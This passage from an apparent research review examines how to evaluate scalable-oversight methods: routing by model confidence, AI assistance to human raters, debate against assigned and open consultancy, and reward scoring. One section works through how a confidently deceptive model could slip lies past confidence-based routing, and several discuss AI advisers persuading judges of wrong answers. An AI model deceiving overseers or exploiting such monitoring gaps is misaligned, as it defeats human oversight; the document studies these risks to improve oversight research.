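Even the 2.0 points are doubtful, because they compare the first wave of unassisted people with a later group that was open to anyone from the earlier experiments. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that practice may partly explain why the later group did so well. In the later wave, which gave everyone a similar chance to practise, individual unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. With these new ratings of the same sentences, routing to unassisted raters still beat the AI by 2.6 points, but showing raters quotations added only another 0.2.

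The help also didn't improve people's ratings enough to replace the rule. When assisted people in the later wave rated every sentence themselves, they beat unassisted people but not the AI, so they must also have lost to routing.

### What each kind of help did when the AI was wrong

Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of raters. In her talk, Bridgers explained that an overall gain isn't enough to judge them by, because the help may improve people's answers when the AI is right and worsen them when it is wrong. The next table separates the two cases for the 280 low-confidence sentences. It gives individual accuracy in percent where available, and otherwise the direction of any statistically significant change. The three figures marked "about" come from converting the study's regression coefficients to percentages.

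| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results only | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Verdict only | higher | no clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | higher | about 53 |
| Quotations and reasoning, no verdict | higher | no clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86 | about 43 |
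| The same, with confidence | 84 | about 46 |
| Two reports arguing for opposite verdicts | no clear change | no clear change |

People who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed it closely. Compared with similar people who had no help, they were about 15 points more accurate when the AI was right and nearly 20 points less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about two in five of these sentences, so the losses from over-reliance nearly cancelled out the gains. People who saw only the quotations had the material the AI had found but still had to draw their own conclusion. This was the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right without lowering it when the AI was wrong.

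Across all 280 sentences, quotations raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). But this was the best of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, and it wouldn't be significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. When raters could earn a bonus for accuracy, the gain was smaller (72.4% against 68.9%) and no longer significant. The two opposing reports, a simple form of debate, produced the lowest score, 64.9%. They gave people twice as much text as the next longest kind of help, and people may have stopped reading.

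On the low-confidence sentences, the AI's full report lowered practised raters' individual accuracy from 74.1% without help to 70.0%. People who have become better at a task can lose more accuracy by deferring to an AI that is guessing.

### Making the comparison fair

A researcher can tilt this comparison towards either side, most obviously by changing the number of votes. If three people whose errors are independent are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78.4% of the time. Sending the unsure half of the earlier example to three people instead of one therefore raises the rule's score from 82.5% to 86.7%. Expecting one assisted person to beat that score would be unfair, as would comparing a vote of four assisted people with a rule that consults one. Jain and colleagues dealt with this by limiting both sides to the same number of ratings per sentence.

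Both sides should also use the same kind of people and the same amount of work. The unassisted first wave completed 25.2 ratings an hour, while the group that saw quotations completed 14.8. At those rates, six assisted ratings take as long as about ten unassisted ones. Part of the difference is probably because the first wave rated all the sentences and the other group rated only the harder ones. But every kind of help slowed people down, and extra votes might have been a better use of that time.

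Researchers should also choose the threshold, like the model's prompt, on questions they won't use in the final comparison. Jain and colleagues chose 0.62 because it was among the best on the same 1,918 sentences, which they name as a key limitation. The rule would still have beaten the AI with any plotted threshold below 0.74, so their choice probably exaggerates the gain but isn't the reason there is one. They also chose the threshold using the unassisted ratings, which if anything favours the rule over the help.

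Bayesian rules need even more care because they have more quantities to estimate. Steyvers and colleagues fitted theirs on three quarters of the pictures and tested it on the rest. But *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that their theoretical results treat these quantities as known. A real supervisor, who has no answer key, would have to estimate them on easier questions, where the same model confidence may correspond to a different accuracy.

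Some sandwiching experiments don't allow this comparison. Bowman and colleagues, for example, never combined people's answers with the model's. Open-ended tasks make the comparison even harder, because there is no obvious way to take a vote between two long documents.

### How good the decisions could have been

Beating a rule may only show that the rule was poor. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring people against the best decision the available information allows. Its scale runs from the score for always following whichever party is better on average to the score of an ideal decision-maker, who sees the question and both answers, knows how reliable each party is in each situation, and chooses between them. If the model's confidence is the only clue in the earlier example, the scale runs from 77.5% to 82.5%, and the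 assisted people's 81% is 70% of the way up.

The upper limit is hard to estimate because most questions appear only once, so an ideal decision-maker who learns from the test data will know which party was right on each of them. In the example, this decision-maker would score 93.25%, the share of questions on which at least one party is right, but nobody could achieve this without the answer key. For a more cautious estimate, Guo and colleagues group similar cases and check the result on held-out data.

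They applied the scale to earlier experiments. In one on spotting fake hotel reviews, the top of the scale was barely above the bottom because people's own judgements added almost nothing to the AI's. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown complementarity, however good the help was. In another, on questions from the US law-school admission test, participants with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. They followed the AI slightly too often, but this did little harm. Most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions, so they needed a better way to tell its good answers from its bad ones, rather than advice to trust it less.

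In a later paper, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on detecting deepfake videos to measure how much of the useful information in the data each set of decisions contained. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of it, and unassisted people's decisions about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions contained about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves.

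These benchmarks suit an AI that gives a prediction and perhaps highlights a few words. Guo and colleagues can assume that this kind of explanation adds nothing to what their ideal decision-maker already knows. But a chatbot can supply facts that are in neither the question nor its answer, so people who ask it good questions could score above a ceiling estimated from the separate answers. That would be strong evidence that the interaction helped, because no rule for choosing between those answers could explain it.

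### A model that is confidently deceptive

Routing uses the model's own confidence to decide which of its answers people check. In the Google DeepMind project, people saw only 280 of the 1,918 sentences, and the rule accepted the AI's rating on the other 85%. A deceptive model could give the same false answer on every attempt, and its confidence would be high because the answers agreed. In a reply to comments on the project, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues accept that AI systems could learn to deceive and sabotage, and to behave differently once they are in use.

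Suppose the model in the earlier example lies on a fifth of the questions where it appears confident. Its accuracy on those questions, which are half the total, falls from 95% to 76%, and routing's accuracy falls from 82.5% to 73%. The lies affect a tenth of all questions. If the assisted people got all of those right when the model was honest, they would now beat the rule as long as they caught more than a fifth of the lies. So, as in the comparison with the model alone, assisted people could lose to the rule when the model is honest but beat it when the model lies.

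But talking to a deceptive model can also make people less accurate. In the Google DeepMind study, on sentences where the AI was unsure, people's accuracy fell from 61.5% to about 43% when it gave wrong verdicts with reasons, even though it wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A model that was trying could lower accuracy further. The only answers a model can't influence are those people give before any contact with it, and a vote can use them on every question. Under the weights calculated earlier, four people who agree can overrule even the confident model, whereas routing never collects their answers.

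The possibility of deception is a good reason not to adopt routing as an oversight method, but it doesn't justify leaving routing out of an experiment. If people assisted by an honest model are no more accurate than routing, their accuracy gives no evidence that the interaction added anything. A claim that they would beat routing when the model is dishonest needs its own test. Researchers could make the model lie on some questions, keep the routing threshold they chose when it was honest, and score routing and the assisted people on the same questions.

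## Beating a single AI adviser

Debate studies usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI adviser, because consultancy stands in for RLHF. A method meant to improve on RLHF should give people something that one persuasive answer doesn't. Comparing debate with unassisted judges can't show that debate does this, because a single adviser might have helped the judges just as much. But researchers must choose which answer the adviser defends, and that choice can reverse a study's conclusion.

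### An adviser with an assigned side

Assigned consultancy works as follows.

1. The researchers take a question with one right and one wrong answer.
2. They tell the adviser which answer to defend. They either pick it at random or run the question twice, once for each answer.
3. The adviser makes its case, the judge asks questions, and the adviser replies.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, or when the judge has heard enough, the judge chooses an answer.
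5. The researchers average the judges' accuracy over the sessions with right and wrong advice.

Let *a* be the share of right advice that the judge accepts and *w* the share of wrong advice. When the advice is wrong, the judge is right only by rejecting it, so the average accuracy is

½*a* + ½(1 − *w*) = 50% + (*a* − *w*)/2.

If the adviser is right half the time, a judge who accepts right advice 90% of the time and wrong advice 60% of the time scores 65%. The score depends only on the gap between these two rates. That gap is also the agent score difference if the adviser's reward is the judge's acceptance. A judge who believes everything scores 50%, the same as one who tosses a coin.

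### An adviser free to choose

In *Open consultancy*, Fabien Roger (2024) argued that debate researchers should use a stronger baseline, in which the adviser picks its own side. He described it as a way to train an AI that might be trying to deceive its supervisors. The AI picks an answer and argues for it, a non-expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and that estimate is the AI's reward. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even an AI that would prefer to mislead people gets a higher reward for defending the truth.

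Suppose that the adviser picks the right answer a share *q* of the time. The judge's accuracy is then

*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*).

With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the judge from the earlier example scores 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 87.5%. The next table compares a debate score of 80% with several baselines that use this judge.

| Baseline | Score, % | Debate's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
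| Assigned consultancy | 65 | +15 |
| Open consultancy, adviser right 80% of the time | 80 | 0 |
| Open consultancy, adviser right 95% of the time | 87.5 | −7.5 |
| The 95% adviser's own choice, with no judge | 95 | −15 |

The last row is there because Roger takes the AI's pick as the final answer once training is over, instead of asking the judge for a verdict. In an experiment without training, this is the same as the model answering alone. Other researchers score the judge's verdict, because that is the feedback a developer would train on.

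The calculation assumes that judges treat both kinds of adviser alike. But a judge who knows the adviser chose its own side will probably trust it more, which would raise both *a* and *w*.

### Three early studies

The best-known comparisons date from 2023 and 2024 and used models that are now several generations old. They still matter because later studies copied their designs.

Michael and colleagues used people as advisers because they expected skilled debaters to argue better than the models of the time. Twelve of their 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. The judges answered hard questions from QuALITY without seeing the story. A consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges could get as much text from one consultant as from two debaters.

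Judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a significant difference (p = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. The standard error of that difference is about 6 points, so debate with GPT-4 could have been anywhere from 15 points worse than consultancy to 11 points better.

Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. For judges' average accuracy with consultants to be 74%, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. Debate's 84% is slightly below that and 24 points above the 60% judges scored with dishonest consultants, so its whole lead comes from the sessions in which the judge heard only the case for the wrong answer. In about half of the consultancies where the judge chose wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of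 a dishonest consultant.

Michael and colleagues also scored judges on their confidence. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who stopped at once and said 50% would score −1. Human debate averaged −0.89, human consultancy −1.24, AI debate −1.20 and AI consultancy −1.16. Because the score penalises long sessions and confident mistakes, only human debate scored better than consulting nobody.

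Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a clearer result from AI debaters. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used a model to select the most persuasive. The judges again couldn't see the story. Khan and colleagues also tested judges without any help, and model judges with the full text. For people, they took the full-text score from the dataset's annotators and expected it to be a lower bound.

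| Condition | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60 | 48 |
| Assigned consultancy | 78 | 54 |
| Debate | 88 | 76 |
| Full text | 89 | 92.5 |

Human and model judges both scored 28 points higher with debate than with no help. A single adviser who was wrong half the time raised people's scores by 18 points but models' scores by only 6. Omitting either baseline would hide this difference. Models scored 48% without help and 54% with the single adviser. Quanta Magazine reported the 54% as the result of "debate-free tests", which a reader could easily take to mean that the models had no help.

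The full-text row also gives a rough estimate of how well the adviser would have done by answering the question itself, since the adviser also had the story. Debate with model judges scored about 16 points lower.

How strong the consultancy baseline was depended on the settings. Selecting more persuasive arguments made consultants better especially at defending wrong answers, so judges' accuracy fell, whereas in debate it rose. Extra rounds helped model judges in consultancy but not in debate. A researcher who chooses highly persuasive advisers and short conversations will therefore see a larger lead for debate.

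In both studies, the advisers had a text that the judges lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested tasks without this information asymmetry. It used 128 questions from each of nine tasks: three with a hidden text, five without one and one that included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the adviser or debater, and four models of equal or lesser ability were the judges, though only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the images. The direct-answering baseline, in which the judge model answers the question alone, is equivalent to the unassisted human.

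| Tasks | Debate against assigned consultancy | Debate against direct answering | Debate against open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | better | better, except with the weakest judge | worse |
| No hidden text | better | better with one judge, worse with two, unclear with one | about equal with the strongest judge, worse with weaker ones |
| Images | better | no clear difference | about equal |

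Debate appears to work everywhere in the first column. In the second, most of its benefit is on tasks where the judge is missing a text, and even there judges did best when they read the text themselves. In the third, debate never comes out ahead.

When the judge and the debaters had the same information, the judge's own reasoning could still lead it to the wrong verdict. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had misjudged. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument. They suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models whose training favours direct answers, and that some training in judging might help.

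In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues got their open consultancy results by selecting the assigned consultancies in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself, rather than by running new conversations. The first version of these results was wrong because they had accidentally used the judge model's choice of answer instead of the adviser's. They looked for bugs because Roger had questioned the low scores in a discussion of the paper's forum post. The correction raised open consultancy above debate for the weaker judges.

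The adviser's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images. Kenton and colleagues report that judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. In the notation above, *a* and *w* were nearly the same, so the judges added almost nothing and the score came from the adviser's accuracy. When the adviser was wrong, judges noticed far more often in debate than with a single adviser. Which method looks better therefore depends on whether one counts all the questions or only those the adviser got wrong.

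### Where a lead of ten points comes from

Later studies with people again found that debate outperformed assigned consultancy. In Carro and colleagues (2026), participants improved after reading debates but not after questioning a single consultant. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested people with strong opinions. The first studies had avoided such opinions by using fiction that judges knew nothing about.

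Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Each participant judged whether claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. They gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one assigned GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The experiment included 448 sessions with debaters and 448 with a consultant.

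Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. Because they had also answered beforehand, the 10.1-point lead can be split into the rise in accuracy with debate, the fall with consultancy, and the initial difference between the two conditions.

| | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, before and after, % | 63.2 → 70.1 | 64.2 → 71.1 | 62.0 → 69.0 |
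| Consultancy, before and after, % | 61.4 → 60.0 | 63.4 → 55.9 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| Debate's final lead, in points | 10.1 | 15.2 | 4.7 |
| – from debate's own gain | 6.9 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| – from consultancy's loss | 1.4 | 7.5 | −5.0 |
| – from the difference at the start | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 points, and the other 3 points of its lead are unrelated to how well it worked. The 7-point gain is reasonably secure because the published percentages imply that debate moved a judge to the right answer in 74 sessions and away from it in 43.

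Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for people with mainstream views (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7 points), but debate helped both groups by almost exactly the same amount. The advantage differed because consultancy harmed people with mainstream views and helped sceptics. That harm accounts for about half of the 15.2 points. For sceptics, more than half of debate's lead existed before anyone had talked to an AI.

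Even the harm to mainstream judges is uncertain. Consultancy changed 35 of their answers from wrong to right and 52 from right to wrong, an imbalance that would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the sessions were independent. By chance, their consultants also defended the wrong answer slightly more often than the right one, in 119 of 227 sessions. Weighting right and wrong advice equally raises the judges' final score from 56% to 57%. Rahman and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and consultancy in the effect of a person's views (p = 0.13).

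The confidence scores show a similar pattern. Rahman and colleagues report Brier scores, which average the squared distance between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231 and consultancy 0.335, while a judge who had no idea and always reported 50% confidence would score 0.25. Debate therefore did much better than consultancy but only slightly better than that uninformed judge.

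### What an open consultant might have scored

Neither Michael and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues let the adviser choose its side, but their results for right and wrong advice allow a rough estimate of what would have happened if they had. In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right in 183 of the 218 sessions with right advice and 86 of the 230 with wrong advice. Putting these rates into the formula for open consultancy gives the adviser accuracy, in percent, at which open consultancy would tie with debate.

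| Advisers | Judge's accuracy with right advice | With wrong advice | In debate | Adviser accuracy for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | about 88 | 60 | 84 | 86 |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 74 | 87 | 78 | 69 |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 84 | 37 | 70 | 70 |

For the first row, Michael and colleagues estimated that someone who had read the story could get at most about 92.5% of the questions right. An open consultant that accurate would have brought judges to about 86% accuracy, which is no worse than debate. Debate's 10-point lead over assigned consultancy would have disappeared against this baseline.

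In the third row, GPT-4o had relevant sources for each claim, so it could probably have picked the right answer more than 70% of the time. If it had been right on 90% of the claims, judges would have scored about 79%, and debate would have lost by 9 points instead of winning by 10.

The middle row shows the reverse pattern. Judges did better when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, so open consultancy would beat debate only if the adviser were right *less* than 69% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell it was arguing for the wrong answer, whereas a judge who caught no lie could still doubt an honest adviser. With fewer than 40 sessions of each kind on average, the difference between 74% and 87% could also be chance. Still, the result shows that an assigned consultant isn't always the easier baseline to beat.

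These estimates could be too low, because judges who knew that the adviser had chosen its side might have accepted more of its right advice. They could also be too high, because an adviser that chooses freely tends to go wrong on the hardest questions, where judges are least likely to notice. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were less accurate with a mistaken open consultant than with an assigned one defending a wrong answer. The overestimate is small if the adviser is nearly always right. In the original example, raising *w* from 60% to 90% lowers open consultancy's score only from 87.5% to 86%.

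### Whether an assigned consultant is a fair opponent

In the discussion under *Open consultancy*, a researcher who had used the 50/50 design defended it by arguing that if a model is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting both methods from even odds prevents this and makes it easier to see how much useful information each method gives the judge. The researcher did not intend assigned consultancy as a practical way of answering questions.

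Assigning the adviser a side to argue also produces more cases in which the adviser is wrong, which is mostly when a supervisor is needed. An adviser that is right 95% of the time will be wrong on only about five of a hundred questions, but one assigned the wrong side half the time will argue for a wrong answer on fifty. Assigning sides also shows what would happen if a previously reliable model started to mislead people.

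The main criticism of comparing debate with assigned consultancy is that debate could win even if the debaters' challenges to each other don't help the judge. In every debate, the judge hears someone argue for the truth, while in half of assigned consultancy sessions, the judge hears only a case against it. Kenton and colleagues themselves call consultancy a weak baseline for a similar reason.

Their results support the criticism, at least for model judges. When they cut debates from three rounds to one, accuracy didn't change significantly. In a one-round debate, both sides write at the same time, so the judge reads two opposing arguments and neither side can answer the other. If rebuttal were the source of debate's advantage, removing it should have lowered accuracy. Khan and colleagues' model judges also did best after one or two rounds. Human judges may differ, since Michael and colleagues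 found that in a quarter of the debates judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after one round, before anyone could expose a lie. Double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each side, directly tests whether rebuttal matters.

Roger replied that the right baseline depends on the question. Researchers trying to make debate work can learn a lot from assigned consultancy, because it helps show what the opponent adds. But someone asking how best to use an AI they don't trust should compare debate with the strongest alternative rather than assigned consultancy, since nobody would choose to have an adviser argue for a random answer. The defender of the 50/50 design thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the AI also picks the answer it expects to win with.

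Roger went further and argued that open consultancy could beat debate even with a deceptive AI. In *Open consultancy*, he imagines a judge whose reactions are mostly noise. On average, the judge finds the case for the truth more convincing than the case for the falsehood by only a fifth of the standard deviation of either. In a debate, the judge compares two noisy impressions and picks the truth about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, the AI chooses which answer to defend. An AI trained to be convincing can't predict the noise, so it maximizes its expected reward by defending the truth every time.

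This example assumes that putting two arguments side by side doesn't change how convincing each one is. Khan objected that much of debate's value comes from the comparison. A skilled adviser could write a plausible proof that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either one alone. If falsehoods are as convincing as truths when heard alone, a deceptive AI in open consultancy can choose the false answer every time, while assigned consultancy would still lead to the right answer half the time. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference starts to matter.

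The scores above don't settle this, because the studies prompted models to argue and didn't train them on the judges' verdicts. Roger most wanted to see an experiment that trains an adviser to be as convincing as possible, lets it choose its side, and checks whether it ends up defending what it believes or whatever is easiest to make convincing.

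## Stricter controls and scores that test for truthfulness

Replacing a single adviser (consultancy) with a debate changes several things. The judge reads a case for each answer, sees the two cases side by side, and usually has more text to read. The AI systems do roughly twice as much computing. Each debater can also answer the other, which is the only change specific to debate. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, any of these changes could be the reason. To isolate the effect of one change, researchers need a comparison group that gets all the others.

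| Part under test | What the comparison group should get |
|---|---|
| The AI's explanation | The same answer from the AI, without an explanation |
| Arguments about some evidence | The same evidence, without the arguments |
| Rebuttal | Arguments for both answers, by advisers who can't see each other's |
| A critic | The same answer and the same defence of it, without the critic |
| Any method that uses more AI calls | The same amount of computing, spent on extra advisers or votes |

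Parrish and colleagues controlled for evidence this way by showing some readers quotations without arguments. Reading time is harder to match. People with a longer transcript have less time for each sentence if everyone has the same time limit, but they also spend longer thinking about the question if everyone works at their own pace. One solution is to give both groups equally long texts, as Michael and colleagues did by letting a consultant write twice as much per round as each debater.

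### Adding one part of debate at a time

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) built a series of controls that moves from consultancy to debate in small steps. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to argue about QuALITY stories that the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, couldn't see. The test used 433 questions from the HARD subset. The accuracies below are averages over several stages of the advisers' training.

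| Method | What the judge gets | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One adviser arguing for an assigned answer, wrong half the time | 68 |
| Ensembled consultancy | One adviser for each answer in separate sessions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72 |
| Double consultancy | Both advisers' speeches together, though neither adviser has seen the other's | 75 |
| Debate | Both sides' speeches together, with a second round in which each side can respond | 77 |

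Ensembling helps with a judge who is too easily persuaded. Suppose A is the right answer. After hearing the case for A, the judge gives A a probability of 80%. After hearing the case for B in another session, the judge gives B 60%, which leaves 40% for A. If the sessions are scored separately, the judge is right once and wrong once. Ensembling averages the two probabilities for A to get 60%, so the combined verdict is right.

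Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points. Four of these come from hearing a case for each answer, and three more from seeing the two cases together. The remaining two points may not come from rebuttal, because the last step also replaces consultants who had trained alone with debaters who had trained against opponents. When Arnesen and colleagues cut debates to a single round, which left no room for rebuttal, judges were just as accurate. Two points is also about the standard error of a single score on 433 questions, although using the same questions for each method makes the comparison more precise than that.

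The judge can weaken a baseline too. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned the judge on human verdicts to correct this, which made consultancy harder to beat.

Training the advisers made the difference between debate and consultancy clearer. Judges were 4 points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the same model before it was trained to win (p < 10⁻⁶). They were no more accurate with trained consultants, even though the share of sessions in which consultants convinced the judge rose from 36% to 50%. For that share to rise by 14 points without a change in accuracy, judges must have accepted about 14 points more of the right advice and 14 points more of the wrong advice.

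Their speeches fit this explanation. Trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before training, while trained consultants quoted less and mostly repeated themselves. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the trained judge's particular weaknesses.

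### When people know that the model is usually right

In these experiments, the judge starts from even odds and doesn't know which answer the AI itself would give. A real supervisor often sees the model's answer first and has good reason to think it is probably right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hearing both sides still helps under those conditions.

Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They were told that the model was right most of the time but not always. The questions were chosen so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, which fixed the accuracy of the model alone at 75%. Participants answered, chatted with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by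 a model, one for each option. Everyone received instructions based on the tactics that had seemed to work in the 2022 experiment, such as asking about each option separately.

Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a clear improvement but still significantly below the model's 75%. People who read the two arguments reached 73% and the others 69%, which was not a significant difference. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped people when the model was wrong. They made people more reluctant to move towards the model's answer, which is useful only on the one question in four that the model gets wrong.

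The results also give a rough estimate of how often people corrected the model's wrong answers and overturned its right ones. Participants gave the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, so *c* was 37.5%. Overall accuracy was 71%, so they must have overturned about 18% of the model's right answers, which is *o*. The ratio of *c* to *o* was therefore about 2, and they needed 3 to beat a model that is right 75% of the time. The 37.5% is a generous estimate, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to the right answer during the chat, and people may simply have followed it. Recchia and colleagues found 40 cases, about 21% of the model's mistakes, in which people had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together.

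Believing that the model is usually right changes what a comparison measures. Someone who trusts an assigned consultant completely scores 50%, so any method that makes people less trusting could raise scores substantially. In this experiment, participants would have scored higher, at 75%, if they had trusted the model completely. Everyone had been told the same thing about the model, so the results can't separate the effect of that belief from the effect of a persuasive chat. Researchers could separate them by telling different groups different things about the same model's accuracy.

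Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data and found that assisted MMLU participants were less accurate when they exchanged more than one turn with the assistant. They suggest that participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest. This strategy, a form of routing, could score higher than either the person or the model alone without anyone checking an argument, but it would stop working once models knew everything the participants did. However, people probably talked for longer about harder questions, which could also explain the pattern. A better test would compare short and long conversations about the same question.

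In a second study, Recchia and colleagues showed all participants long answers written by GPT-4 and let them research the claims online. One group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to check its answers. The comparison is well matched because both groups had the same answers and web access. The guidance gave no overall advantage, and after their research both groups were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones.

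### A critic that is free to agree

Assigning sides makes an AI argue for something it may not believe. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removes assigned sides from both debate and its baseline, open consultancy. In open consultancy, one model proposes a solution and defends it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Debate adds a second copy of the model, which reads the solution, decides whether it agrees, and explains why. The proposed solution is the same in both versions, so a difference in the judge's verdicts can't come from a better or worse solution.

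The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with coloured grids. The judge had full access to the information in each task, and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. In all five debater-judge pairings, the debater could solve more of the problems than the judge.

Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1 because one-sided advice tends to make judges approve everything. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

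2 × (right uses of the verdict) / (2 × right uses + wrong uses + missed uses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose that 70% of solutions are correct. A judge who approves all of them has an accuracy of 70%, but an F1 of 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge who recognises 70% of correct solutions and 70% of incorrect ones is also 70% accurate, but has a macro-F1 of 0.67. Accuracy treats these judges as equals, although only the second could teach a model anything.

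The next table gives the gain in macro-F1 from adding the critic. It also shows, based on a review of transcripts, how often judges who reached the right verdict had done some checking of their own.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over open consultancy, in points | Judge checked, consultancy → debate, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99 → 98 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88 → 91 |
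| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100 → 100 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82 → 31 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67 → 53 |

A simpler judge prompt improved the consultancy baseline in the first pairing and cut the gain from 14 points to 7.3. Nearly half of the original gain had come from a prompt that happened to suit debate better. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure, so the real gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

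The critic's opening statement produced nearly all of the gain. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the three successful pairings reached the same verdict 94 to 99% of the time. They also report that on the code problems, adding a second independent consultant to match the compute used in debate didn't close the gap with debate. They left the same test on the puzzles for later work.

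Elasky and colleagues offer two conditions to explain why debate helped in three pairings of critic and judge but not in the other two. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and both failed in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. The match could also be a coincidence. With five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would still rank the two unsuccessful ones last one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues considered at least three measures. They describe the result as a well-supported hypothesis. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), their rewritten account of the work, adds a mathematics task and attributes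 the split to whether the judge is above some threshold of capability.

Debate may also not have beaten the baseline of copying the critic's verdict. In the three successful pairings, judges who had read the critic came within 3 points of the critic's own macro-F1, so copying would have done about as well. Debate did improve on consultancy, but mostly by transferring a stronger model's judgement to a weaker one. This is useful if the critic is honest. Otherwise the result depends on how well the judge checks the critic's claims, and the critics in these pairings had no incentive to mislead.

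### Scoring the reward

Accuracy and macro-F1 both measure how good the judge's verdicts are with the AI systems of today. The agent score difference measures what those verdicts would teach an AI. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues define it as

log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for *that*. If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29 with natural logarithms. A positive number means that telling the truth pays better.

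The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the example they add up to 1.4 because the judge tends to believe whoever is speaking. They do add up to 1 in a debate between identical debaters who speak at the same time, because both probabilities come from the same transcript. They also add up to 1 for a judge who hears nobody. If that judge gives the true answer a probability of 70%, the agent score difference is log 0.7 − log 0.3, or 0.85. The persuadable judge's difference is only 0.29, so talking to the adviser made honesty less rewarding than having no conversation would have.

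Scoring the reward makes the comparison with an unassisted judge fair, because any facts the judge learns through a debate count toward the debate's contribution to the reward. But the measure doesn't show where an advantage comes from, so the controls for evidence and rebuttal are still necessary.

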